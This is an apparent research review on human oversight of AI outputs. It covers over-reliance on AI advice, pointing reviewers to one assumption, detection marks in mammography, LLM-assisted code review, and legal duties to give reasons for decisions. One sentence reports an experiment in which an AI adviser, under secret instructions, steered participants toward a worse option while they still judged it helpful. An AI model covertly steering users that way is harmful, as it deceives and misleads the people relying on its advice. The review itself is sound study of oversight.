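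Participants opened only 45 of the 112 items that Sidecar showed them. Some of the rest did not match what the reader wanted to know. One designer with no coding background saw gaps in an algorithm that she had been happy to leave to the agent, but she would rather have known where the agent got its spacing and fonts. Pu and colleagues relied mostly on ratings and interviews and did not count errors, so their results show that people noticed more of the agent's decisions but do not show whether the finished work was better.

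### When several options made things worse

More alternatives do not always help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. An AI system advised them in one of three formats, and each physician also decided one case without it. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance.

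| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who received a single recommendation did best, even though the system's recommendations for these cases were poor. Their lead was statistically significant only over the group shown options to avoid. No format clearly beat having no advice.

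Sivaraman and colleagues found that physicians often treated a weak recommendation as a starting point and chose a neighbouring treatment, such as one with a little more fluid. When the advice was bad, these neighbouring choices were optimal much more often than choices further from the recommendation. However, physicians chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and this increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was bad.

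Three differences may help explain why these experts corrected the AI's advice while the analysts in the Anthropic trial mostly adopted it. The physicians were working in their own field, while the analysts were new to farming. The physicians could also adjust a dose, while the analysts had to choose between two options. Finally, the sepsis system didn't generate counterarguments when physicians disagreed. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

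The comments suggest why several options were less useful. One physician complained that "it is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The path maps showed the choices behind each alternative and its result, so a reader could see what produced the disagreement. The physicians got a short list of treatments and had to work out the reasons themselves. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had received the single recommendation. A pointer that gives one assumption, one alternative and what would change is short like the recommendation and explains the disagreement like the path maps. That combination looks promising, but this is an inference from two experiments that tested other things.

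### Explanations that select for the reader

A pointer is an extreme form of selective explanation, and researchers have tested milder ones. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI model. The usual explanation for such a model shows how much weight the model gave each word. Many of those words mean nothing to a reader, and going through them is tiring.

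In this method, people first indicate which words they consider relevant in a small set of examples. A second model learns from these answers to predict which words they would find relevant in a new review, and the explanation prioritises those words. In the first study, with 118 participants, some chose words freely, others criticised the AI's explanation, and a comparison group saw ordinary explanations. In the second study, with 161 participants, the input came from a panel of similar people rather than from the participants themselves.

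The selected explanations matched the correct answers more closely. The researchers found evidence that these explanations improved people's decisions and reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong. People also consistently felt that they understood the model better.

For example, suppose a review reads "I saw it on Friday with great friends, and it bored me", and the model calls it positive. A full explanation might highlight "Friday", "great", "friends" and "bored". Removing the words that a human reader would consider irrelevant adds some human knowledge that the model lacked, and could make "bored" stand out against the positive label.

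The method also differs from a pointer because it chooses words that matter to the reader, which may not be the words that influenced the model. If the model did rely on "Friday", the selected explanation would play down what somebody checking the model needs to see. Lai and colleagues tested selection for relevance, though they also mention selecting for what is unusual or what somebody could change. For a pointer, items would need to be selected by whether the conclusion depends on them and how likely they are to be false.

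Lai and colleagues attribute some of the benefit to people being able to give their own input, not to the selection itself. People who gave input also found the AI more useful, although their overall workload went up. People who have just decided which words count probably read the review more carefully than people who have only seen the AI's highlights. If so, a model that selects one assumption without the reviewer's input would reproduce only some of the gains.

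### People check when checking is cheap

Earlier experiments give good reason to expect that an explanation by itself can make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved results, but explaining its answers did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that it made no significant difference whether the AI explained itself.

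One explanation for over-reliance is that people treat the mere presence of reasons as a sign of quality. Another is that they weigh the effort of engaging with those reasons against the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake, and all three affected over-reliance. They argue that people choose to engage with an explanation when doing so takes less effort than the alternatives and there is enough to gain.

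That looks a lot like the formula for the value of a check, except that reviewers calculate it from their own point of view. In the customs example, the importer keeps the $8,860 that checking the doll heading was worth, but the clerk does the reading. A clerk with thirty more classifications waiting may sensibly skip a check that the importer would want done. A pointer reduces the clerk's work by showing where to look, which is probably the best argument for having one.

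Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) draw a stricter conclusion from the same literature, arguing that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, not simply by describing the AI's reasoning. They also think most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like.

By that standard, some pointers are much better than others. The X-Men pointer directs the reviewer to the notes to the toy heading, which contain strong evidence against the model's reading and take a few minutes to check. The analysts in the Anthropic trial had nothing comparable to check. No document could have shown them that yield per hectare was the right measure and yield relative to cost the wrong one. Analysts at a real cooperative could have asked the board what it cared about, but this one was fictional. The agent's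 argument was therefore the most useful thing they had, which may explain part of the 86%.

The trial is therefore a hard case for pointers. A reviewer who can look up the answer may behave quite differently from one who has to form an opinion, but even a reviewer who can look it up may not check. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less of the test.

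Expertise seemed to help in Ma and colleagues' study but not in Anthropic's trial. Both results can be right, because the study's participants varied more in their knowledge of data science, while everyone in the trial already knew causal inference. Experts can also recognise an invalid solution, but they can't use their expertise to choose between two defensible measures. The study had 20 participants, who chose for themselves how much to delegate, so it can't show that delegating caused the invalid solutions.

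Even a reviewer who checks the named assumption properly may miss an error elsewhere in the output. People can also mistake bad advice for helpful advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment in which most participants called an AI adviser helpful even when it had secret instructions to promote a worse option.

### Asking for the reviewer's view first

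If people follow the model because they see its answer first, one remedy is to have them decide before they see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people who chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. In one design, participants decided before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their decision. In another they had to ask for the suggestion, and in a third they had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The main comparison grouped the three together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first.

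People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefits were larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a company used such a design for every output, reviewers would probably complain and look for ways around it, such as typing in any answer just to see the AI's.

An agent can also sway people who have already committed to a view. In the Anthropic trial, participants who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and about 7% of the time when it agreed. Since the coin made the two cases about equally likely, these participants would have ended up on the agent's side in roughly 77% of their decisions. That is below the overall 86%, but well above the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. The comparison is rough, because participants chose when to take a side, and those who did may have known more to begin with. Some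 of the switches may also have been good ones, made because the agent's argument was strong rather than out of deference.

If the reviewer writes down a view before seeing the model's, anyone, including the reviewer, can later see whether the model changed it. The explanations in the trial did not show this.

A pointer could work this way with a small change in order. Before the reviewer sees "doll, 12%", the system would show a picture of Wolverine, the words of the doll heading and the notes to the toy heading, and ask whether a figure with claws represents only a human being. The reviewer would answer, then see the classification and the assumption behind it. The model would still choose the question, but the reviewer couldn't copy its answer. If the two answers differed, the difference would be worth the rest of the review budget.

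None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement, and it would suit some reviewers better than others. A customs lawyer could answer the question in a few minutes, but a clerk who has never read the notes to a tariff heading may have no view to commit to. The best argument for each reading, or the name of a colleague who knows the tariff, may be more useful to that clerk.

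## What do reviewers miss when they are directed to one place?

Following a pointer may make a reviewer more likely to miss errors elsewhere in the output. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging. Radiologists have worked since the late 1990s with software that shows them where to look, and researchers have counted what the radiologists find and miss.

### Marks on a mammogram

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans a medical image for suspicious patterns, such as a dense mass or a cluster of calcium specks, and marks each one. The radiologist looks at the marked spots and decides whether the patient should come back for more tests.

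The older systems made many marks. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that R2 ImageChecker caught about 90% of cancers in an early evaluation but averaged two marks per case. Fewer than 1% of screening cases contain a cancer, so almost all of those marks were false alarms. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks.

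The same study reported that CAD raised the number of cancers found by 19.5%. But its radiologists read each mammogram before looking at the marks, so the marks could only add to the total. That design can't show whether people search less carefully when they know marks are coming. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared mammograms that American radiologists had read with and without CAD in ordinary practice, and found no benefit. The radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it.

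### Looking at less of the image

In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eye movements of 47 people without medical training as they looked for a target hidden in visual noise. Some of them saw marks from simulated software, which flagged 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors.

In the first experiment, a mark showed where a target might be. People who saw marks did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people who searched without marks. They also looked at a smaller part of each image.

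In the second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify an item rather than find it. People with marks again looked at less of the image, but they were not significantly worse on unmarked targets. The marks didn't improve their results either. So people who look at less of an image don't always miss more, and the harm may be greatest when the target is hard to find.

Marks from detection software don't always shorten a search. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an eye-tracking study of people reading CT scans of the colon. With the marks, readers looked at polyps sooner but spent more time on the scans.

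### When the software missed the cancer

Alberdi and colleagues tested professional mammogram readers on 60 cases, including many where the software R2 ImageChecker had failed. Thirty of the cases contained cancer. The software had marked the right spot in 10 of these, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in 9. Twenty readers saw the cases with the software's marks on a printout beside the films. Another 19 readers then saw the same cases without the marks.

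| Case | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, software marked the right spot | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, software marked only the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, software left no mark | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no mark | 94% | 88% |

Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers and judged several practically invisible. Even excluding the six hardest cancers, the readers with marks caught only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for the other group.

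The two groups were not random samples, because the researchers added the second one only after the first had done so badly. The readers with marks also did 9 points worse on the cancers that the software had marked correctly. That gap was not statistically significant, but it suggests that these readers were weaker or more reluctant to recall anyone. They also made fewer false alarms, which is consistent with reluctance. Subtracting 9 points from the other gaps leaves 16 points for cancers with no mark and only 4 for cancers with marks in the wrong places. This crude correction suggests that a missing mark did much more harm than a misplaced one.

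Naming the wrong assumption is like marking the wrong place on an image, so it may make reviewers only slightly more likely to miss problems elsewhere. An image with no mark is more like an output accompanied by a statement that no single assumption stands out. That statement would be accurate for an output that rests on twenty fairly safe assumptions, but a reviewer could easily take it to mean that nothing needs checking.

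Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers stopped searching when they saw no marks, while others noticed something ambiguous and took the missing mark as a reason to dismiss it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* similarly distinguishes finding a mass from deciding what it is. In one of its experiments, people were more likely to call a cancer benign when the software had marked the wrong place. Other experiments from the same laboratory have not always found this effect. Where it occurs, directing a reviewer to one assumption could change how they judge another, even if they read the part of the output that contains it.

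### After the first find, and when errors are rare

Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for the tendency to miss a second abnormality after finding a first. In a 1990 experiment, Berbaum and colleagues added artificial nodules to chest X-rays, and radiologists then missed more of the real abnormalities in the same images. Later eye-tracking work showed that people often keep looking after they find the first target and still miss the second, so the early stopping that the name implies can't be the whole explanation.

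In the customs case, a reviewer might follow the pointer, read the notes to the toy heading and move the figures from dolls to toys. That corrects a large error, and the reviewer may feel the job is done. But the parties also disagreed about the trading cards, and the reviewer might now approve that part without reading it.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *The message matters* cites estimates that initial breast screening misses 20 to 40% of cancers, and points to research by Evans and colleagues that gives rarity as one cause. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test cases into a clinic's normal workload, where almost every image was healthy, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test cases. When radiologists read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

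A good model's assumptions will usually be sound, so a reviewer who has checked two hundred of those it pointed to and found nothing wrong will probably read the next one quickly. How often these assumptions are wrong therefore determines both how many errors there are to find and how carefully reviewers look for them.

### The Swedish screening trial

Newer software has done much better in breast screening. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

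In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an AI system scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of examinations at each score. Examinations scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until they turned them on at the end of their own reading.

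*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. They include interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. These come closest to a count of all the cancers the radiologists missed, regardless of where the software had pointed, although some only become visible after the screening.

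| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started using the method.

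The result for interval cancers is less decisive. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That met the trial's goal of ruling out a rise of 20% or more. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra 76 would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which makes overdiagnosis less of a concern.

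In MASAI, the AI system both marked the images and set how many radiologists read each one, so the trial can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of the sorting. The sorting was clearly important. In an interim analysis that Springer Medicine reports, the 1.2% of examinations with the highest scores contained 55.7% of the cancers found at screening. Among examinations scoring 1 to 7, radiologists read 5,000 for each cancer they found, so a second reader had little to add. A pointer within one output can't save work by sorting cases.

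Radiologists also knew from the score when to expect a cancer. Hernström and colleagues called this a "beneficial bias" and hoped it would make radiologists more alert on high-risk images and less prone to false alarms on the others. This responds directly to the problem with rare targets. A pointer could similarly include the probability that the named assumption is false, if the model can estimate it.

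The timing of the marks may also matter. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that showing them late lets radiologists complete their usual systematic search first, while marks present from the start may change how they search. The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a mammogram before they see CAD marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*. Telling readers to look first may not be enough. Alberdi's readers were told this, but the printout with the marks was next to them the whole time. In MASAI, the marks stayed off the screen until the radiologist asked for them.

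For most examinations in the AI group, a single radiologist saw a low score and no marks, much like the condition in which Alberdi's readers did worst. The trial's totals can't rule out extra misses in these examinations, but they show that any such misses did not outweigh the gains elsewhere.

### Highlighted facts and comments on code

Studies of written material are fewer and smaller, but some find the same pattern. *HoT* (2025), short for "highlighted chain of thought", prompts a model to highlight the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. In a test, 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, and half of the answers were wrong. Some students saw the answers with highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

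With highlights, students took 47 seconds per answer instead of 62. They correctly accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without highlights. But they caught only 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 72%.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. At these rates, people would accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers with highlights and 28 without. They would also reject about 140 of the right answers with highlights and 190 without. Highlights would therefore raise their overall accuracy from 78% to 81%. In a study that reported only overall accuracy, the highlights would look like a success even though people accepted many more wrong answers.

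Unlike these highlights, which showed what supported an answer, a pointer identifies what might be wrong with it, and that could make people more suspicious. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing this in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to faulty logic, in small Java and Python programs and had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews. For each review, the developers either worked alone, started with a review written by ChatGPT, or started with a review that they believed was automated and that flagged every planted problem.

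Developers who worked alone commented on widely varying parts of the code. Those who began with a review mostly stayed on the lines it mentioned, and they kept 89% of the problems ChatGPT raised. They reported more minor problems than developers working alone, but no greater number of serious ones. Even a complete review saved them no time, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

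Tufano and colleagues' summary doesn't establish that developers missed more serious problems elsewhere. The total was about the same, which could mean that nothing changed or that gains on the flagged lines offset losses on the others. The programs were also short enough to read in full, at 75 to 528 lines. Reviewers who stayed near the comments in a change of thousands of lines would leave much more unread.

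How much reviewers miss by staying near a model's comments depends on what the comments leave out. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 proposed about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers had on the same code, but raised only 10% of the problems those reviewers had reported. Newer models are far better at locating planted bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 3,643 cases in which a model had correctly rejected a faulty program, and the model's explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of them. That figure excludes the faulty programs that the models approved, and finding a planted bug is easier than finding everything an experienced colleague would object to.

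In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, 89% of those asked about AI comments on code they review said they check whether the comments are valid. But checking a comment keeps a developer's attention on the line it refers to and doesn't reveal a bug on another line.

Reviewers may also prefer the arrangement that narrows their search. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two tools at WirelessCar, a company in Sweden. One presented an AI review at the start, and the other answered questions on request. Developers mostly preferred getting the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

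### Finding an assumption and judging it

A CAD mark helps a radiologist find something, but the radiologist usually still has to judge what it is. When a model points to an assumption, nearly all of the reviewer's work is judging it. In the X-Men case, for example, everyone could see Wolverine's claws, but they disagreed about whether the claws mattered.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, separates flagging findings in images from open-ended diagnosis. It finds the strongest evidence of benefit for flagging in breast screening and colonoscopy. Checking a tariff classification is closer to diagnosis, so MASAI's 29% gain is a poor guide to how much pointing a reviewer to one assumption would help.

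Reviewers who are pointed to one assumption probably also look less at unmarked places, since Tufano and colleagues saw this with written comments. This could do less harm with assumptions than with cancers. An unmarked cancer is usually still in the image, where a careful radiologist may see it, but a reviewer without a pointer has to think of an assumption that the output never states. If reviewers rarely manage that, pointing them to one assumption makes them miss few others that they would have caught. Drew and colleagues also found no significant loss on unmarked targets in their second experiment, in which the marks helped people identify targets, but they found no benefit from the marks either.

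On the other hand, judging an assumption takes longer than dismissing a false alarm, which a radiologist can do at a glance. A clerk who follows the pointer to the tariff notes may spend ten minutes on them. If the whole review is limited to fifteen minutes, that leaves five for the trading cards and everything else. The rest of the review would lose this time even if the clerk's attention were perfect.

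### Counting the errors elsewhere

Whether a pointer helps depends on how many errors lie where it leads:

change in errors caught = (share of errors under the pointer × gain there) − (share of errors elsewhere × loss there)

Suppose a pointer raises the chance of catching an error in the named assumption by 30 percentage points and lowers the chance of catching any other error by 10. Both numbers are invented, but the second is in the range of the gaps Alberdi and colleagues found for misplaced marks. With these numbers, the pointer helps reviewers catch more errors overall only if more than a quarter of all errors are in the named assumption.

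In the earlier example of five assumptions, the weakest one accounted for half of the expected errors, so pointing reviewers to it would raise the share of errors they catch by 10 percentage points (0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10). In the example with twenty equally safe assumptions, each one accounts for a twentieth of the expected errors, so the pointer would lower the share caught by 8 points (0.05 × 30 − 0.95 × 10).

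To test pointers, researchers therefore need outputs with known errors both in the named assumption and elsewhere, and a comparison group with the same review time and no pointer. They should report the catch rates for the two kinds of error separately, because a single total can hide a loss, as it would have with the highlighted answers. If they scored only the reading of the doll heading, a reviewer who corrected it but never looked at the trading cards would get full marks. They should also separate the results for pointers to errors from those for pointers to sound assumptions, since reviewers may stop searching once they find an error, or be reassured when they find none.

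## Does stating the basis of a decision help people contest it?

Several laws already require organisations to state the main grounds for a decision. The resulting notices are the closest everyday equivalent to pointers, though the reader is usually the person affected by the decision rather than a reviewer inside the organisation. Like a reviewer, that person has to judge from a short statement whether the decision is wrong and what to check first.

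### Why a lender refused credit

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains this rule, which is part of Regulation B and implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, along with the bureau's official comments. The reasons must be specific, include the principal ones, and accurately describe what the lender considered or scored. Saying that the applicant missed the qualifying score is not enough. If one fact, such as a past bankruptcy, led to an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

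One comment advises that giving more than four reasons "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It does not limit the number of reasons or cite evidence for choosing four, so it is an official opinion about how many reasons people can use.

The comments also describe two acceptable ways to choose the reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for people who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant scored 185.

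| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 70 | 80 | 110 |
| Length of residence | 20 | 38 | 40 |
| Income | 95 | 82 | 90 |
| Total | 185 | 200 | 240 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in length of residence (18 points) when compared with people who barely passed, but in payment history (40 points) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons are accurate, and a notice with room for four would include both, but if there were room for only one, the reason listed would depend on which comparison the lender used.

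The intervention test has the same difficulty, because whether payment history is decisive depends on the value that replaces it. Raising payment history to the average of applicants who just passed would give a total of 195, which is still a refusal. Raising it to the average of all applicants would give 225, which is an approval.

A lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notice may list "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant could use this to discover that the lender has the wrong address history, but wouldn't learn how long a residence the lender wanted, or why it assumes that moving house makes people worse at repaying loans.

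### Current status of the credit rules

The duty to give reasons remains in the regulation after an amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of them to this duty. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* still includes the advice about four reasons.

One of the three changes does limit how an applicant can use the reason for a refusal. The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results, whatever the lender intended. An applicant might learn that they were refused because of their length of residence, and suspect that this factor disadvantages one ethnic group more than others. Under the amended regulation, that suspicion alone is no longer a ground for complaint.

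In May 2025 the CFPB also withdrew many guidance documents, including two circulars on credit refusals (Federal Register, 2025). One had warned that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. The other had warned against ticking the nearest item on the official sample form when it was not the real reason. The agency described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said it was reducing its enforcement to what the law strictly requires. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but they have less official advice on how to do so when they use AI.

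Bank regulators made a similar change in April 2026, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* announced new general guidance on managing models and rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

Giving accurate reasons is harder with machine learning. With a points table like the one above, a lender can look up which factor cost the applicant the most points. A complex machine-learning model may have no such table, so the lender estimates each input's contribution with a separate explanation technique. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) lists validating these techniques in the context where a lender uses them as a step lenders can take. An applicant whose notice names the wrong input might spend months fixing something that would not have changed the result.

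Colorado will require more from 1 January 2027. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that banks will have to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state's rules also cover companies that service loans and collect debts, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing all the data could help someone find an error that the stated reasons missed. But unlike a pointer to one item, full disclosure leaves the customer to work out where to look.

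### Why a platform removed a post

The EU imposes a similar duty on online platforms. Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post or suspend an account for illegal content or a breach of their terms. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the law or term it applied, why the content breaks it, and how to appeal. The duty is in force, and platforms must send their statements to a public database, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

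A statement can meet the formal requirements and still be of little use. In April 2025 the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, filed a complaint about Facebook's moderation decisions. It argued that a standard message that refers generally to the terms of service does not satisfy Article 17, and that the company has to identify which aspect of the content is the problem. The complaint is one side's argument in a dispute and doesn't show how often Facebook's statements fall short.

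A case from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows why that detail matters. The centre is one of the independent bodies that review platforms' decisions under the Act. In December 2025 a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude. The centre found that the photographer had blurred the nipples, in line with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner. It recommended restoring the photo for adults only, which Meta did in March 2026.

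A notice that named only the nudity policy would have been accurate, since the photo showed a naked person. But the decision depended on the assumption that the photo still broke the rules despite the blurring. A useful notice would have named that assumption, as with Wolverine's claws.

Some platforms seem unable to identify the basis of their own decisions. When someone appeals a suspension, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that allegedly broke the rules. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had decided fewer than 150 based on actual content by the end of March 2026. In some of the other cases, the platform said it could not find the post. The platforms may have had good evidence when they suspended these accounts, but neither the user nor the centre could check it.

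### What the EU requires for automated decisions

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". High-risk uses include screening job applications and judging creditworthiness (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law*).

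Under the Act as adopted, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the main requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements but covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain how far people can rely on it yet.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she could not be relied on to pay. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that neither a complex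 formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The court suggested that it might be enough to explain the extent to which changes in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the intervention test. For example, "With two more years at your current address, the answer would have been yes" would tell the customer more than "length of residence", but it would still take the company's rule as given.

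The court also ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it doesn't depend on the AI Act's timetable.

### Millions of appeals

Content moderation provides the most data on what happens when people challenge decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million appeals that users made directly to platforms, which accepted 30% of them. Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures in very large platforms' and search engines' reports for the second half of 2025. The table compares these figures with those of the independent bodies that users can turn to next.

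| Who reviewed the decision | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms (European Commission) | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Platforms (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Independent bodies (European Commission) | January to June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Independent bodies (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
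| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |

The jump from 52% to 85.5% probably doesn't mean that platforms suddenly got worse. When a platform fails to send the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe may decide in the user's favour by default, and 72% of its decisions were defaults. Counting these as losses for the platform raises the centre's figure from 59% to 88%. Maynard does not mention defaults, so the 85.5% may include many cases in which nobody examined the content.

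The platforms' own figures vary widely. In Maynard's tally, YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users appealed, TikTok 46.2% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes. Platforms also differ in what they count as an appeal. Automattic's *Report Appeals* classes 159 of 161 appeals as invalid, so only two were decided.

These figures show that platforms later reverse many of their decisions. They can't show that the statements of reasons helped, because every user is supposed to get one and there is no comparison group. The Act also bans platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means, a rule cited in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026). If software made the original decision, the first person to look at the post might reverse it regardless of what the user wrote in the complaint.

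A higher reversal rate also wouldn't show that specific reasons help people contest wrong decisions. Suppose a platform wrongly removes 200 posts, rightly removes 800, and decides every appeal correctly. With vague reasons, 50 people in each group appeal, so the platform reverses 50 of 100 decisions, or 50%. With specific reasons, the same 50 people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, but only 10 of the others do, because the rest can now see that they broke a rule. The platform then reverses 50 of 60 decisions, or 83%. It has fewer appeals to review, but it corrects the same number of mistakes.

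Saving work may be valuable in itself. According to Maynard, platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in the second half of 2025 for repeatedly making plainly unfounded complaints, and YouTube accounted for most of those suspensions. But to find out whether specific reasons help people correct mistakes, a platform would have to give such reasons to a random half of its users and compare how many wrongly removed posts each half got restored.

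### What a challenger needs besides a reason

Researchers who study contestability generally treat explanation as only one part of it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) lists four parts: the system must explain its decision, the challenger must have grounds for objecting, the two must be able to exchange explanations and objections, and the system must be able to correct itself when an objection succeeds.

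Their example is a lender with a simple set of rules. Someone with a job and no career breaks counts as continuously employed. People who are continuously employed get loans, and everyone else is refused. An applicant who took parental leave could object to three things:

- the refusal itself
- the reasoning that led from her career break to the refusal
- the general rule that only continuously employed people get loans

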